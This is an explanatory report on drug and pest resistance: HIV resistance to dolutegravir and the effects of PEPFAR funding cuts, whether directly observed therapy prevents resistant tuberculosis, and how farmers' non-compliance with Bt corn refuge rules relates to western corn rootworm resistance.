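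The fear of resistance was better founded. Most programmes in poor countries used NNRTIs because they were cheap, but these are the HIV drugs most vulnerable to resistance when patients miss doses. WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2025) reports that among people who had never taken HIV drugs, resistance to one NNRTI, rilpivirine, ranged from none detected in Tajikistan to 16.6% in Eswatini. Most of this resistance must have been transmitted. Still, WHO credits the expansion of HIV treatment with saving tens of millions of lives, so withholding treatment would have been a terrible remedy. Programmes instead moved to a drug that is harder for the virus to resist.

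### Resistance to dolutegravir

WHO has recommended dolutegravir, an integrase inhibitor, for first- and second-line HIV treatment since 2018. According to WHO, more than 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries who stay in care on dolutegravir combinations suppress the virus within 6 to 24 months. Reported rates of resistance to the drug range from about 1% to 90%, largely because researchers tested very different groups.

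*HIV viral non-suppression and drug resistance among persons who inject drugs* reports the lowest rate, from Kenya. *HIV-1 drug resistance among people living with HIV receiving dolutegravir-based anti-retroviral regimens* describes a national survey in Uganda that used stored blood samples. The most recent figures, from Lesotho, are in the *Abstract Supplement HIV Glasgow 8–11 November 2026, Glasgow, UK/Virtual*. The two highest rates are from clinics in Mozambique, reported in *HIV Dolutegravir resistance and multiclass failure in Mozambique* and *Dolutegravir Resistance in Mozambique*.

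| Group tested, all taking dolutegravir | Share with dolutegravir resistance |
|---|---|
| Kenya: people who inject drugs, with detectable virus | 1 of 93 samples, in a minority of the virus |
| Uganda, 2022: adults with unsuppressed virus after at least nine months | 3.9% |
| Uganda, 2022: children in the same situation | 6.6% |
| Lesotho: people with repeated detectable virus | 7.9% (24 of 303) |
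| Lesotho: people who met WHO's definition of treatment failure | 9.9% (14 of 142) |
| WHO summary of four countries: the group with heavy earlier treatment and detectable virus | 19.6% |
| Mozambique, five centres: confirmed failure, tested after six months of adherence support | 46.4% (13 of 28) |
| Maputo, Mozambique: confirmed failure in patients beyond first-line treatment | 89.5% (51 of 57) |

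These are percentages of people with unsuppressed virus, not of everyone taking dolutegravir. Suppose 10,000 adults take the drug and 5% of them have unsuppressed virus. If 3.9% of those 500 people have resistance, that is about 20 people, or 0.2% of everyone on treatment. At 19.6%, it would be about 100 people, or 1%. The comparison is also rough because the Lesotho team counted low-level resistance and the Ugandan survey did not.

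The very high rates in Mozambique partly reflect how clinics chose whom to test. Both groups received help with adherence before testing. That help often lets patients whose only problem was missed doses suppress the virus again, so those whose virus is still not suppressed are more likely to have resistance. In Kenya, by contrast, many patients had detectable virus but hardly any had resistance to dolutegravir, so other causes, such as missed doses, probably explain most of the detectable virus. About 40% of the same samples had NNRTI resistance.

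WHO reported that resistance was higher than clinical trials had suggested, and then attributed this mainly to poor adherence, according to Medical Brief's *WHO elaborates on resistance to ARV medicine*. Treatment decisions probably mattered too. The 19.6% group had switched to dolutegravir while they had high viral loads, according to WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2024). In Lesotho, patients with dolutegravir resistance tended to have had detectable virus on earlier combinations and to carry virus resistant to other drugs. Such patients may have had a gap in components even if they took every tablet, with dolutegravir getting little help from the other drugs in their combination.

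Staying on the same treatment is risky once resistance has developed. *High Virological Failure in Patients With Major DTG-Associated DRTs Continuing on Standard Dose DTG* (Ombajo, Penner and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in patients who still had detectable virus after adherence counselling and whose virus had at least one major dolutegravir resistance mutation. Treatment often failed in those who stayed on the standard dose.

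The most alarming figures come from a South African modelling study cited by WHO. It projects that dolutegravir resistance among people whose dolutegravir treatment is failing will rise from 18% in 2023 to 42% by 2035 if nobody takes measures to prevent it. In the example above, 42% of those whose treatment is failing would be 210 of the 10,000 people, or about 2%. Observations so far do not show such a rise. In Lesotho, researchers found no increase since their earlier analysis, which used data up to 2023. But Lesotho may differ from South Africa, and a few years without an increase does not rule out one by 2035. WHO describes the worldwide data as limited.

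### When the supply fails

Refill records don't show whether a patient failed to come for tablets or the clinic had none to give. In British Columbia, where the drugs were free and came from one programme, a gap usually meant that the patient had stopped taking them, but elsewhere it may not. Oyugi and colleagues found that interruptions predicted resistance among patients in Kampala who had to buy their own tablets, and some of those patients may have missed doses because they could not afford more.

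Shortages also change the pattern of missed doses. A patient's lapses are usually scattered and largely unrelated to other patients', but when a clinic runs out of drugs, its most careful patients stop along with the rest and may go without for weeks. These long interruptions are especially risky with NNRTIs, and adherence counselling cannot prevent them. Stock-outs of HIV drugs were still occurring in 2024, according to a WHO news release reproduced by POZ.

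The largest recent disruption began on 20 January 2025, when the United States froze its foreign aid. Its HIV programme, PEPFAR, was then supporting treatment for an estimated 20.6 million people, according to *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response*. A waiver soon allowed some services to resume, but clinics closed, staff lost their jobs and drug supplies were disrupted. *A snapshot of how U.S. funding cuts impacted HIV care* describes continuing effects on staff, infrastructure and drug supplies in Kenya after the waiver.

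Treatment did not collapse everywhere. Over 20 million people received treatment through PEPFAR in 2025, according to CDC's *Monitoring HIV Drug Resistance Fact Sheet*, updated in July 2026. But that yearly total does not show how many of them went without tablets for some weeks.

In South Africa the government paid for 86% of HIV treatment, so most of the drug budget did not depend on American money. But PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, had funded community health workers who helped patients stay in treatment, as *U.S. Funding Cuts and Health System Challenges in Community-Based HIV Programmes* explains. If nobody follows up patients who stop coming, they can miss months of treatment even when the clinic has plenty of tablets. The records would show this as poor adherence, although a funding decision contributed to it.

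The most widely quoted figures for the harm from the disruption to PEPFAR come from models. They include an estimate of more than 120,000 deaths by November 2025 and a projection of 6.6 to 8.7 million new HIV infections by 2029 if the programmes PEPFAR supports end altogether. These figures do not show how much resistance the interruptions caused. Measuring that would take repeated surveys of patients whose treatment is failing, and *The HIV/AIDS response as we knew it is over* warns that the cuts have also put surveillance systems at risk.

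## Did watching patients take their tablets prevent drug-resistant tuberculosis?

In directly observed therapy (DOT), another person watches the patient swallow each dose. Health authorities adopted it for tuberculosis (TB) partly to prevent resistance, and resistance fell in several places that introduced it. But those places changed other things at the same time, and in randomised trials observation did little to raise the share of patients cured. Hardly any of the trials measured resistance. There is better evidence that patients whose TB already resists one drug are the most likely to acquire resistance to another, and observing them does not help if they have been prescribed the wrong drugs.

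### DOT and DOTS

TB treatment lasts at least six months, and many patients feel well and want to go back to work long before it ends. Researchers in Madras and Hong Kong began watching patients take their drugs in the 1960s. WHO later made this part of a programme called DOTS (directly observed therapy, short-course). *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Administered vs Directly Observed Therapy Effect on Microbiologic Failure* (Pasipanodya and Gumbo, 2013) lists the programme's five parts: political commitment from governments, better laboratories, a continuous supply of good drugs, records of patients' progress, and direct observation.

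The evidence is easy to misread because the names DOT and DOTS are so similar. A country that adopts DOTS may get reliable drug supplies and accurate diagnosis for the first time, so its results can improve even if watching patients swallow tablets adds nothing. The difference matters for budgets because observation is the most expensive part of the programme. Karumbi and Garner (2015), in *Directly observed therapy for treating tuberculosis*, cite costs from Pakistan of $310 for treatment observed at a health facility and $164 for treatment that patients supervised themselves. Patients who have to travel to a clinic also lose time and wages. Some critics reject DOT on principle because they consider it coercive and think it leaves patients no active part in their own care.

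### Texas and New York

The best-known evidence for directly observed therapy (DOT) comes from Tarrant County, Texas, where health staff began watching nearly all TB patients take their drugs in November 1986. *The Effect of Directly Observed Therapy on the Rates of Drug Resistance* (Weis, Slocum and colleagues, 1994) compared the next six years with almost seven years before the change. The paper uses "primary resistance" to mean resistance in patients who had not been treated before. Multidrug-resistant (MDR) TB resists at least isoniazid and rifampicin, the two most important TB drugs.

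| | Unsupervised, 1980–1986 (407 episodes) | Observed, 1986–1992 (581 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary resistance | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| Acquired resistance | 14.0% | 2.1% |
| Relapse | 20.9% | 5.5% |
| Relapses with MDR TB | 25 | 5 |

Acquired resistance fell by 85%, even though more of the later patients were homeless or injected drugs. However, the county changed its tuberculosis drugs as well as its supervision, and an extra effective drug makes resistance less likely with or without supervision. *Risk Factors for Acquired Rifamycin and Isoniazid Resistance* (Rockwood, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2015) lists the early combination as isoniazid, rifampicin and ethambutol. The later one contained isoniazid, rifampicin and pyrazinamide, and some patients also took ethambutol or an injected drug. CDC, the US public health agency, reported that by mid-1990, after an outbreak, the health department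 was starting every patient on four drugs.

The fall in primary resistance is also hard to credit to observation alone. Patients with primary resistance caught a resistant strain from someone else, so their own adherence did not cause it. Observation may have helped indirectly, by curing people who would have spread such strains, but better drugs would have done the same.

New York City had a much larger problem. In April 1991, 30% of previously treated patients with positive cultures had bacteria resistant to both isoniazid and rifampicin, as did 7% of those without earlier treatment. The city greatly expanded DOT, and MDR TB declined. But hospitals also improved infection control, which stopped patients from catching resistant strains on the wards. In CDC's *Initial Therapy for Tuberculosis in the Era of Multidrug Resistance*, national advisers recommended DOT from the start of treatment,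 together with four-drug combinations and resistance tests for every patient. Clinics that followed this advice changed three things at once, so their results cannot show how much DOT contributed.

### What happened in randomised trials

A randomised trial can separate the effect of observation from that of the rest of the programme, because the groups use the same clinics, laboratories and drug supply. In Pakistan, researchers randomly assigned 497 newly diagnosed patients to observation by a health worker, observation by a family member, or treatment on their own with a visit every two weeks to collect drugs. Patients under observation were no more likely to be cured (risk ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.12). About a third of patients dropped out whether or not they had an observer. Because observers can't watch patients who have stopped coming, the trial tested the effect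 of offering DOT rather than the effect of taking every dose.

Karumbi and Garner pooled this trial with others in a Cochrane review, a standardised summary of all the trials on a question. Across five trials with 1,645 participants, observation raised the chance of cure by 8%, from about 62 patients in 100 to 67, but the confidence interval ran from a 9% reduction to a 27% increase. The chance of completing treatment rose by 7%, and that interval also included no effect.

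The results depended on how often the unobserved patients visited the clinic:

| Clinic visits by patients without an observer | Risk ratio for cure with DOT (95% confidence interval) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1.15 (1.06 to 1.25) | 900 |
| Every two weeks | 0.96 (0.83 to 1.12) | 497 |
| Weekly | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) | 248 |

Watching patients take their tablets seemed to help only where the alternative was a monthly visit. Karumbi and Garner suspect that the benefit came from more frequent contact with health staff. This is plausible but uncertain, because each row of the table draws on only one or two trials. Results were similar whether the observer was a relative or a community health worker, and whether the patient took the drugs at home or at a clinic.

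### Too few resistant cases to compare

Pasipanodya and Gumbo wanted to know whether DOT affects the bacteria themselves, not just whether patients finish treatment. They combined ten studies, five of them randomised, with about 12,500 patients on either full DOT or self-administered treatment.

| Outcome | DOT | Self-administered | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping out | 8.8% | 19.4% | 9 |
| Treatment failure | 1.5% | 1.7% | 10 |
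| Relapse | 3.7% | 2.3% | 3 |
| Acquired resistance | 1.5% | 0.9% | 2 |

Fewer patients dropped out under DOT, but treatment failure was equally rare in both groups, and Pasipanodya and Gumbo concluded that DOT was no better at preventing failure, relapse or resistance. The evidence on failure is fairly strong, but the evidence on resistance is weaker. The confidence interval for the risk ratio for resistance ran from 0.20 to 9.98, so the data are consistent with DOT preventing four-fifths of acquired resistance or increasing it about tenfold.

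The two studies of acquired resistance also have problems. In one, an Indian trial, unsupervised patients took drugs daily for eight months, while supervised patients took them twice a week for six months. Any difference between the groups could come from the drug schedule rather than the supervision.

*Tuberculosis treatment outcomes* (Jasmer, Seaman and colleagues, 2004) described the other cohort, 372 patients in San Francisco. Of the 149 patients who started on DOT, 97.8% were cured or completed treatment, against 88.6% of the 223 who took their drugs unsupervised. None of the DOT group died of TB, but 5.5% of the others did. Rates of failure, relapse and acquired resistance were similar in the two groups. Pasipanodya and Gumbo's percentages for resistance correspond to no cases in the DOT group and two in the other, so the study could have detected only a very large effect.

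San Francisco required DOT for patients it expected to miss doses, rather than assigning patients at random. That should have made the DOT group look worse, but it did better. The result is some evidence that observation saves lives in a well-funded programme, though the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how ill they were at the start.

Patients who drop out also usually provide no later sample, so researchers cannot tell whether their bacteria became resistant. If resistance is more common among people who stop and restart treatment, studies will miss more of it in the group with more dropouts, and DOT will look less useful than it is.

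### Do missed doses cause resistance in TB?

Patients who miss doses tend to have worse results. *The importance of adherence in tuberculosis treatment clinical trials* (Vernon, Fielding and colleagues, 2019) reports a pooled analysis of three trials of shorter treatment. Among patients on the standard six-month treatment, 9% of those who took every dose had an unfavourable outcome, compared with 16% of those who took 90 to 99% of doses and 37% of those who took less than 90%. Only 43 patients were in the lowest group, but the pattern was the same among patients on four-month treatment.

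Some of this difference may not be due to the drugs. Vernon and colleagues cite an old trial of a heart drug in which men who took their placebo faithfully had mortality as low as men who took the drug faithfully. People who follow instructions may be healthier or better supported to begin with. An unfavourable outcome is also not the same as resistance, and Vernon and colleagues call the proposed mechanisms linking missed doses to resistance in TB largely speculative.

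Some studies do link missed doses or treatment without DOT to acquired resistance. In an Indian trial of 327 patients with both TB and HIV, included in a review by Rockwood and colleagues, 17 patients acquired MDR TB, and those who took less than 90% of their doses were at higher risk. In a Taiwanese cohort in the same review, patients without DOT had nearly three times the odds of acquiring resistance.

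Laboratory experiments, however, suggest that missed doses alone may not cause resistance. Gumbo's team grew TB bacteria in a hollow-fibre system, which exposes them to drug levels that rise and fall as they would in a patient. Treatment failed only when the researchers skipped more than 60% of doses, and even then no resistance emerged. One possible reason is that isoniazid and rifampicin both leave the body within about a day. A patient who skips all the tablets soon has neither drug in the blood, unlike an HIV patient who stops a combination containing efavirenz. But the experiments included no immune system or damaged lung tissue, and they may not reproduce the erratic ways patients take tablets.

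### Full adherence but too little drug

Gumbo and colleagues have argued that differences in how people absorb and clear the drugs are a more important cause of resistance than missed doses. Two patients can take the same tablets on the same schedule and have very different amounts of drug in their blood. For example, inherited differences in a liver enzyme make some people break down isoniazid several times faster than others.

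Suppose a patient takes isoniazid and rifampicin once a day, and each starts at 16 times the level needed to suppress the bacteria. If both have a half-life of three hours, both fall to that level after 12 hours. But if the patient clears isoniazid faster, with a half-life of one hour, it falls to that level after four hours, and rifampicin acts alone for the next eight. Over six months of perfect adherence, that adds up to about 60 days of treatment with one drug. The example exaggerates the danger, because TB bacteria grow slowly and some drugs go on affecting them after levels fall. But it shows how a patient who never misses a dose can still be treated with only one drug for part of every day.

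Bacteria may also face only one drug at an effective level because of where they are in the lungs. TB forms walled-off lesions and cavities there, and drugs penetrate them to different degrees. Resistance arose in a similar way in Feder and colleagues' HIV simulations.

Some patients' TB has become drug-resistant even though they took nearly all their doses under observation. Dworkin, Easton and colleagues (2024), in *Acquired rifamycin resistance among patients with tuberculosis and HIV*, searched New York City's records from 2001 to 2023 for patients whose TB became resistant to rifampicin or the related drug rifabutin. They found 20 among 16,637 people with TB, and at least 16 of them had HIV. Of those 16, three had taken 97 to 100% of their expected doses under observation during their first illness. One of the three completed two seven-month courses with full compliance and then relapsed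 with resistant TB.

Low drug levels may explain such cases, because HIV can impair the absorption of TB drugs. But HIV also weakens the immune system, and some of these patients took rifampicin or rifabutin only two or three times a week for part of their treatment. Only one of the 16 cases arose after 2009, and Dworkin and colleagues suggest that better HIV treatment, daily dosing and fewer people having both infections may all have contributed to the drop.

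Earlier records from San Francisco show a similar pattern. Relias Media's *Epidemics of HIV and Tuberculosis Foster Drug-Resistance* describes a review of 2,612 cases with resistance tests from 1985 to 1994, in which 14 patients acquired resistance without evidence of medical mismanagement. Rockwood and colleagues report that 79% of the patients with acquired resistance in that study had HIV, as did 27% of the patients chosen for comparison.

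Participants at a 2016 meeting on resistant TB concluded that researchers were increasingly attributing resistance to drug levels instead of poor adherence, though they still listed poor adherence among the likely causes (*Proceedings from the CIHLMU 5th Infectious Diseases Symposium 2016*). The two explanations are compatible, since a patient who clears a drug quickly has less margin for missed doses, but they suggest different remedies. If drug levels are the main problem, clinics should measure them and adjust the dose, an approach that McCallum and Sloan (2017) discuss in *The importance of clinical pharmacokinetic–pharmacodynamic studies*.

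### Who acquired resistance in California

Acquired resistance is so rare in well-run programmes that studying it requires very large numbers of patients. *Antituberculosis Drug Resistance Acquired During Treatment* (Porco, Oh and Flood, 2012) used California's records of TB cases reported between 1994 and 2006. One patient in 688 acquired multidrug-resistant (MDR) TB during treatment, and the risk depended heavily on which drugs the bacteria already resisted when treatment began.

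| Resistance before treatment | Patients who acquired MDR TB |
|---|---|
| Neither isoniazid nor rifampicin | 1 in 1,909 |
| Isoniazid | 1 in 113 |
| Rifampicin | 1 in 23 |

Part of this contrast follows from the definition of MDR TB, because bacteria that already resist isoniazid need only one more kind of resistance to meet it, while fully susceptible bacteria need two. But only one patient in 1,455 acquired resistance to rifampicin alone, so a risk of one in 113 is still very high by comparison.

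People with HIV had about five times the odds of acquiring MDR TB. Patients with lung cavities who did not have DOT throughout treatment also had higher odds (odds ratio 2.65, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 6.69). The interval barely excludes no effect, and patients without full observation may have differed in other ways. Still, observation would plausibly matter most for these patients, because cavities contain very large numbers of bacteria and therefore more mutants. Porco and colleagues recommend DOT throughout treatment for patients with cavities, HIV or existing resistance, which is cheaper than observing everyone.

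### How standard treatment can add resistance

Standard treatment begins with two months of isoniazid, rifampicin, pyrazinamide and ethambutol, followed by four months of isoniazid and rifampicin. If the bacteria already resist isoniazid and nobody has tested for it, the patient has three effective drugs for two months and then only rifampicin for four. Any surviving mutant that resists rifampicin can then multiply and leave the patient with MDR TB, even if someone watches them take every dose.

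In the Indian trial that compared daily with twice-weekly drugs, 23 of the 227 patients whose bacteria resisted isoniazid at the start acquired resistance to rifampicin, compared with 3 of the 825 whose bacteria were fully susceptible. Across 15 studies, Rockwood and colleagues found that patients with existing resistance to one or more drugs were nearly five times as likely to acquire more. In New York, four of the 16 patients studied by Dworkin and colleagues began with isoniazid-resistant TB and ended with multidrug-resistant TB.

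Patients can acquire further resistance after they start treatment for MDR TB. *Acquired Drug Resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis and Poor Outcomes* found that 19 of 141 such patients became resistant to additional drugs. *Risk Factors for Acquisition of Drug Resistance during Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Treatment* reports that in Arkhangelsk, in northern Russia, resistance to the injected drug capreomycin was more common in patients who received fewer than three effective drugs.

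The remedy is to test the bacteria early and choose drugs that still work, but many programmes cannot do this for everyone. In 2025 only 59% of newly diagnosed patients had a WHO-recommended rapid test, according to Tribune Online's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026). The most widely used rapid tests detect resistance to rifampicin but not to isoniazid, so they can miss the patients for whom standard treatment is most likely to create MDR TB.

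### Resistance that patients catch

Watching patients take their tablets can directly prevent only resistance that arises during treatment, and most resistant TB today probably comes from transmission. In 2024 an estimated 3.2% of people with a first episode of TB had bacteria resistant to at least rifampicin, down from 4.7% in 2015 (ContagionLive, 2025, citing WHO figures). Like the patients with primary resistance in Texas, these people must have caught a resistant strain.

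WHO estimates that 10.6 million people developed TB in 2025 and that 370,000 of them had rifampicin-resistant TB. If nine in ten of the 10.6 million were having their first episode, and 3.2% of those had resistant TB, as in 2024, then roughly 305,000 people would have caught resistant TB, or 82% of all resistant cases. At 2.5%, the bottom of WHO's range for the 2024 figure, the share would be 64%.

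Studies of individual patients show that doctors can easily mistake a second strain for resistance that developed during treatment. In Arkhangelsk, researchers compared the genetic fingerprints of bacteria from 32 patients whose resistance results had changed during treatment. In 15 patients the strains did not match, so these patients had probably caught a second strain or had carried two from the beginning. Without the fingerprints, all 32 cases might have looked like treatment failures.

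Genetic fingerprints can also miss transmission. Metcalfe, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Determinants of Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Clusters, California, USA, 2004–2007*, found that 25 of 121 MDR infections belonged to clusters of matching strains, a sign of recent spread. The other 96 patients had not necessarily acquired their resistance during treatment, because someone who caught MDR TB in another country would usually have a strain that matched nobody else's in California.

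Curing resistant TB therefore also helps prevent it in others, but in 2025 still only 42% of people with resistant TB received treatment, according to Tribune Online.

### WHO's current advice and resistance to bedaquiline

WHO still conditionally recommends observed treatment over unsupervised treatment. It prefers observation at home or in the community to observation at a clinic, and trained observers to family members, and it accepts video as a substitute. Its evidence includes the Tarrant County study and the randomised trials from Pakistan, South Africa and Thailand. The preference for home over clinic fits the concern about travel and lost wages better than it fits the cure rates, which were almost the same in the trials.

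For resistant TB, WHO now recommends six-month treatments built around bedaquiline, a newer drug. TB Alliance's *WHO Report Shows TB Gains, But Funding Gaps Threaten Momentum* describes the main combination as bedaquiline, pretomanid and linezolid, with or without moxifloxacin. Among patients treated for resistant TB, the share on the recommended six-month treatment rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. This is good for patients, because earlier treatments took much longer, but many more of them now depend on a single drug, bedaquiline.

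Doctors have already found bedaquiline-resistant TB, including in people who had never taken the drug. Resistance is a particular concern because bedaquiline remains in the body for months, while its partner drugs disappear within days, so a patient who stops treatment early is left with bedaquiline alone. The same happens when HIV patients stop taking efavirenz, but for much less time. A single mutation can also make the bacteria pump out both bedaquiline and clofazimine, another drug for resistant TB, so neither drug does much to prevent resistance to the other.

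The trials in the Cochrane review took place between 1995 and 2008, before bedaquiline was in use. Watching patients take their tablets made little difference to cure rates in these trials, but that may not be true for bedaquiline, which stays in the body much longer than the drugs taken with it.

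## How many farmers skipped the refuges they had to plant, and did insects become resistant because of it?

By 2008 at least a quarter of American farmers who grew Bt corn were breaking the refuge rule, and the true share was probably higher. Missing refuges probably sped up resistance in several pests. But the western corn rootworm, the best-documented American case, might well have become resistant within a few years even if every farmer had complied. The corn contained too little toxin to kill all the rootworms that carried one copy of a resistance gene, and the refuge the EPA required was probably too small to make up for that.

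### What the rule required

Bt corn came onto the American market in 1996 as a defence against the European corn borer, a caterpillar. When EPA renewed its approval of the corn in 2001, it required growers in the Corn Belt to plant at least 20% of their corn with non-Bt varieties, either inside the Bt field or within half a mile of it (Jaffe 2009, *Complacency on the Farm*). This refuge had to be 50% of the corn in areas where farmers also grew Bt cotton.

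From 2003 seed companies also sold Bt corn that kills rootworms, beetles whose larvae eat the plant's roots. Its refuge also had to be 20%, but inside the Bt field or right beside it. "Stacked" corn kills both pests, and a single refuge for both had to meet the stricter distance rule. Everyone who bought Bt corn signed a contract to follow these rules, and the seed companies had to report to EPA each year on how many growers complied.

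### How many growers complied

Jaffe's employer, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, used a freedom of information request to get the companies' reports for 2005 to 2008. According to the reports, 91 to 92% of growers surveyed by telephone from 2003 to 2005 said they had planted a large enough refuge, and 93 to 96% said they had planted it close enough. The surveys covered only corn borer varieties until 2006, when the companies added the other two types. Compliance then fell for all three.

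| Type of Bt corn | Measure | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn borer | Survey: refuge large enough | 89% | 80% | 78% |
| Corn borer | Survey: refuge close enough | 96% | 88% | 88% |
| Corn borer | Company visits: both | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| Rootworm | Survey: refuge large enough | 89% | 80% | 74% |
| Rootworm | Survey: refuge close enough | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| Rootworm | Company visits: both | 95% | 90% | 85% |
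| Stacked | Survey: refuge large enough | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| Stacked | Survey: refuge close enough | 92% | 66% | 66% |
| Stacked | Company visits: both | 90% | 90% | 86% |

Jaffe concluded that about 25% of growers did not comply in 2008, on 13.23 million acres, up from 2.29 million in 2005. The acreage grew partly because Bt varieties rose from 35% to 57% of all American corn. The 13.23 million acres are 27% of the 49 million acres of Bt corn planted in 2008, close to the share of growers who did not comply, so the figure seems to include all the Bt corn on their farms. The missing refuges covered much less land, at most about 2.6 million acres, because even farmers who planted only Bt corn would have needed to replace just a fifth of it.

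The 25% figure is probably too low because it treats the size and distance rules separately. Only 63% of surveyed rootworm corn growers met the distance rule in 2008, so at least 37% were breaking the rules. If compliance with one rule was independent of compliance with the other, only 47% met both (0.74 × 0.63). This estimate rests on a survey of only 103 growers, but *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar figure, stating that only half of the Bt corn in the Midwest complied with both rules.

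### Why the figures differ

For *Bt Corn Farmer Compliance With Insect Resistance Management Requirements* (2005), Buttel, Merrill and colleagues sent questionnaires to 2,000 corn growers in each of Minnesota and Wisconsin in spring 2002. They worked out compliance from farmers' answers about how many acres of each kind of corn they had planted and where. In Minnesota, 84% of Bt corn growers had a large enough refuge and 71% had laid it out correctly, but only 62% had done both. About 31% had broken one requirement and 7% both. In Wisconsin, 72% met both requirements.

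These percentages are approximate. Fewer than half of the farmers replied, and the paper is a draft whose tables do not match its text. One table shows full compliance at about 75% in both states, while the paper's summary gives a range of 60 to 75%, well below the industry's figures.

The surveys also covered different farms. Buttel and colleagues note that the industry's telephone surveys left out farms with fewer than 200 acres of corn. US Department of Agriculture data, which included small farms, showed that 21% of Bt corn growers in ten Midwestern states had too little refuge in 2002. Small farms planted too little refuge more often than large ones.

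The company visits may have overstated compliance, because company employees or seed dealers inspected their own customers, whom they had reason not to offend. The companies also did not choose the farms at random or publish how they chose them. Telephone surveys can overstate compliance too, because some farmers will not admit to breaking a contract.

In 2007 the industry replaced its telephone survey with an online one, and the reported share of growers of corn-borer-resistant corn who planted a large enough refuge dropped from 89% to 80% in one year. The companies said they could not rule out that the new method accounted for some of the drop. But the new method cannot explain why their farm visits also found less compliance over the next two years.

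Polls about farmers' plans measure intentions rather than compliance. Around 2011, 75 to 80% of corn growers at a series of meetings in Illinois said they intended to comply that spring, and 5 to 10% planned no refuge at all, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Growing numbers of corn farmers ignoring refuge requirement*. Some who intended to comply may not have done so, and growers who attend such meetings may be better informed than the rest.

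The same problem arises in Canada. Mann (2009), in *Corn pest group urges refuge compliance*, reported that compliance among surveyed growers in Ontario, Quebec and Manitoba fell from 84.5% in 2003 to 67.8% in 2007. The Canadian regulator's audits found better compliance. The share of growers who planted any refuge rose from 91% in 2005 to 93% in 2008, while the share who planted enough fell from 94% to 82%. The share who planted enough in 2005 is larger than the share who planted any, so the second pair of figures probably covers only growers who planted a refuge. In that case, about 76% of all growers planted enough in 2008.

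Most of these surveys treat a refuge of 19% and no refuge as the same failure. Farmers who broke the size rule often planted no refuge. According to government data for 2002, about 2,360 Minnesota farms had too little refuge, and 1,680 of them had planted only Bt corn. In Wisconsin, 920 of the 1,040 farms with too little refuge had planted only Bt corn. The seed companies classed 65% of the violations they found on their visits between 2003 and 2008 as "significant", but kept their definition secret.

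### One generation of selection

To see how much a missing refuge matters, suppose that one copy in 1,000 of a certain gene makes insects resistant to Bt corn, and that insects mate at random. About two insects in 1,000 are then hybrids, with one resistant copy and one ordinary copy. Suppose also that all insects survive in the refuge, while on Bt plants those with two resistant copies survive and those with none die.

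Let r be the share of the corn that is refuge, and h the share of hybrid insects that survive on Bt plants. Across the whole area, a share r of fully susceptible insects survives, while the share of hybrids that survives is r + (1 − r)h. While resistance is rare, nearly all copies of the resistance gene are in hybrids, so the gene's frequency grows by a factor of about (r + (1 − r)h)/r each generation.

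If the dose is high enough to kill every hybrid, h is zero and this factor is 1. Resistance then spreads only through the one insect in a million with two copies of the gene. If 30% of hybrids survive and the refuge is 20%, the factor is 0.44/0.2, or 2.2. The table gives exact results and the number of generations until more than half of all copies of the gene are resistant.

| Refuge | Hybrids that survive on Bt plants | Growth in the first generation | Generations to pass one half |
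|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 1.004-fold | More than 250 |
| 2% | None | 1.05-fold | 26 |
| 50% | 30% | 1.3-fold | 25 |
| 20% | 30% | 2.2-fold | 9 |
| 2% | 30% | 15-fold | 3 |

With a high dose, resistance hardly grows in the first generation even if the refuge shrinks from 20% to 2%. With a low dose, resistance doubles in that generation with a 20% refuge and increases 15-fold with a 2% refuge, so skipping refuges does the most immediate damage where the dose is too low. But compliance also achieves less when the dose is low. With a 20% refuge, resistance takes over in nine generations if 30% of hybrid insects survive, compared with more than 250 if none do.

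The refuge in this calculation is the share of non-Bt corn in the area where insects mate, which may be much larger than one farm. When 35% of American corn was Bt, most farmers who skipped their refuge probably had neighbours whose ordinary corn could replace it. By 2008 Bt corn made up 69% of the corn in Iowa, and about 80% of fields in some areas. Neighbours' corn also does little to slow resistance in an insect that rarely leaves the field where it hatched.

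### The western corn rootworm

In 2009 farmers in Iowa found severe rootworm damage in corn that produces Cry3Bb1, the first Bt toxin sold against this pest. Gassmann and colleagues collected beetles from four damaged fields and from five fields where nobody had reported damage to Bt corn. They hatched the beetles' eggs and put the larvae on Bt and non-Bt plants in the laboratory for 17 days. After correction for deaths on non-Bt plants, 52% of larvae from the damaged fields survived on Cry3Bb1 corn, compared with 17% of larvae from the other fields. On corn with a different toxin, Cry34/35Ab1, survival was 11% in both groups.

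All four damaged fields had grown Cry3Bb1 corn for at least three years in a row. Across the nine fields, larvae survived better the more years their field had grown it (a correlation of 0.83). One comparison field had grown it for four years and had no obvious plant damage, but its larvae had the highest survival of any comparison field, at 32%.

This is good evidence that repeatedly planting corn with the same toxin selected for resistance, but it does not show that missing refuges caused the resistance. The researchers asked farmers what they had planted in each field since 2003, but not whether they had planted refuges. They suggest that too few refuges and the low dose may each have contributed. The damaged fields had also grown no soybeans in those seven years, whereas the comparison fields had grown them about a fifth of the time. Rootworm larvae live mainly on corn roots, so a year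 of soybeans interrupts their life cycle.

Rootworms also meet few of the conditions the refuge strategy needs. EPA (2015) minutes of a scientific panel describe the Bt corn sold against them as "non-high dose", meaning some susceptible insects survive on it. *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (Gassmann, 2021) reviews studies in which resistance was usually not recessive, so at least some hybrid insects survive too. It cites an estimate that 5 to 20% of the relevant gene copies were resistant at the start, which is 50 to 200 times the frequency in the calculation above.

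Separate refuges are also less useful against rootworms because most adult beetles move only about 40 metres a day and females often mate close to where they emerge. Many survivors in a Bt field therefore never meet an insect from the refuge. Resistance seems to do rootworms little harm, and in one experiment it persisted for at least six generations without exposure to the toxin.

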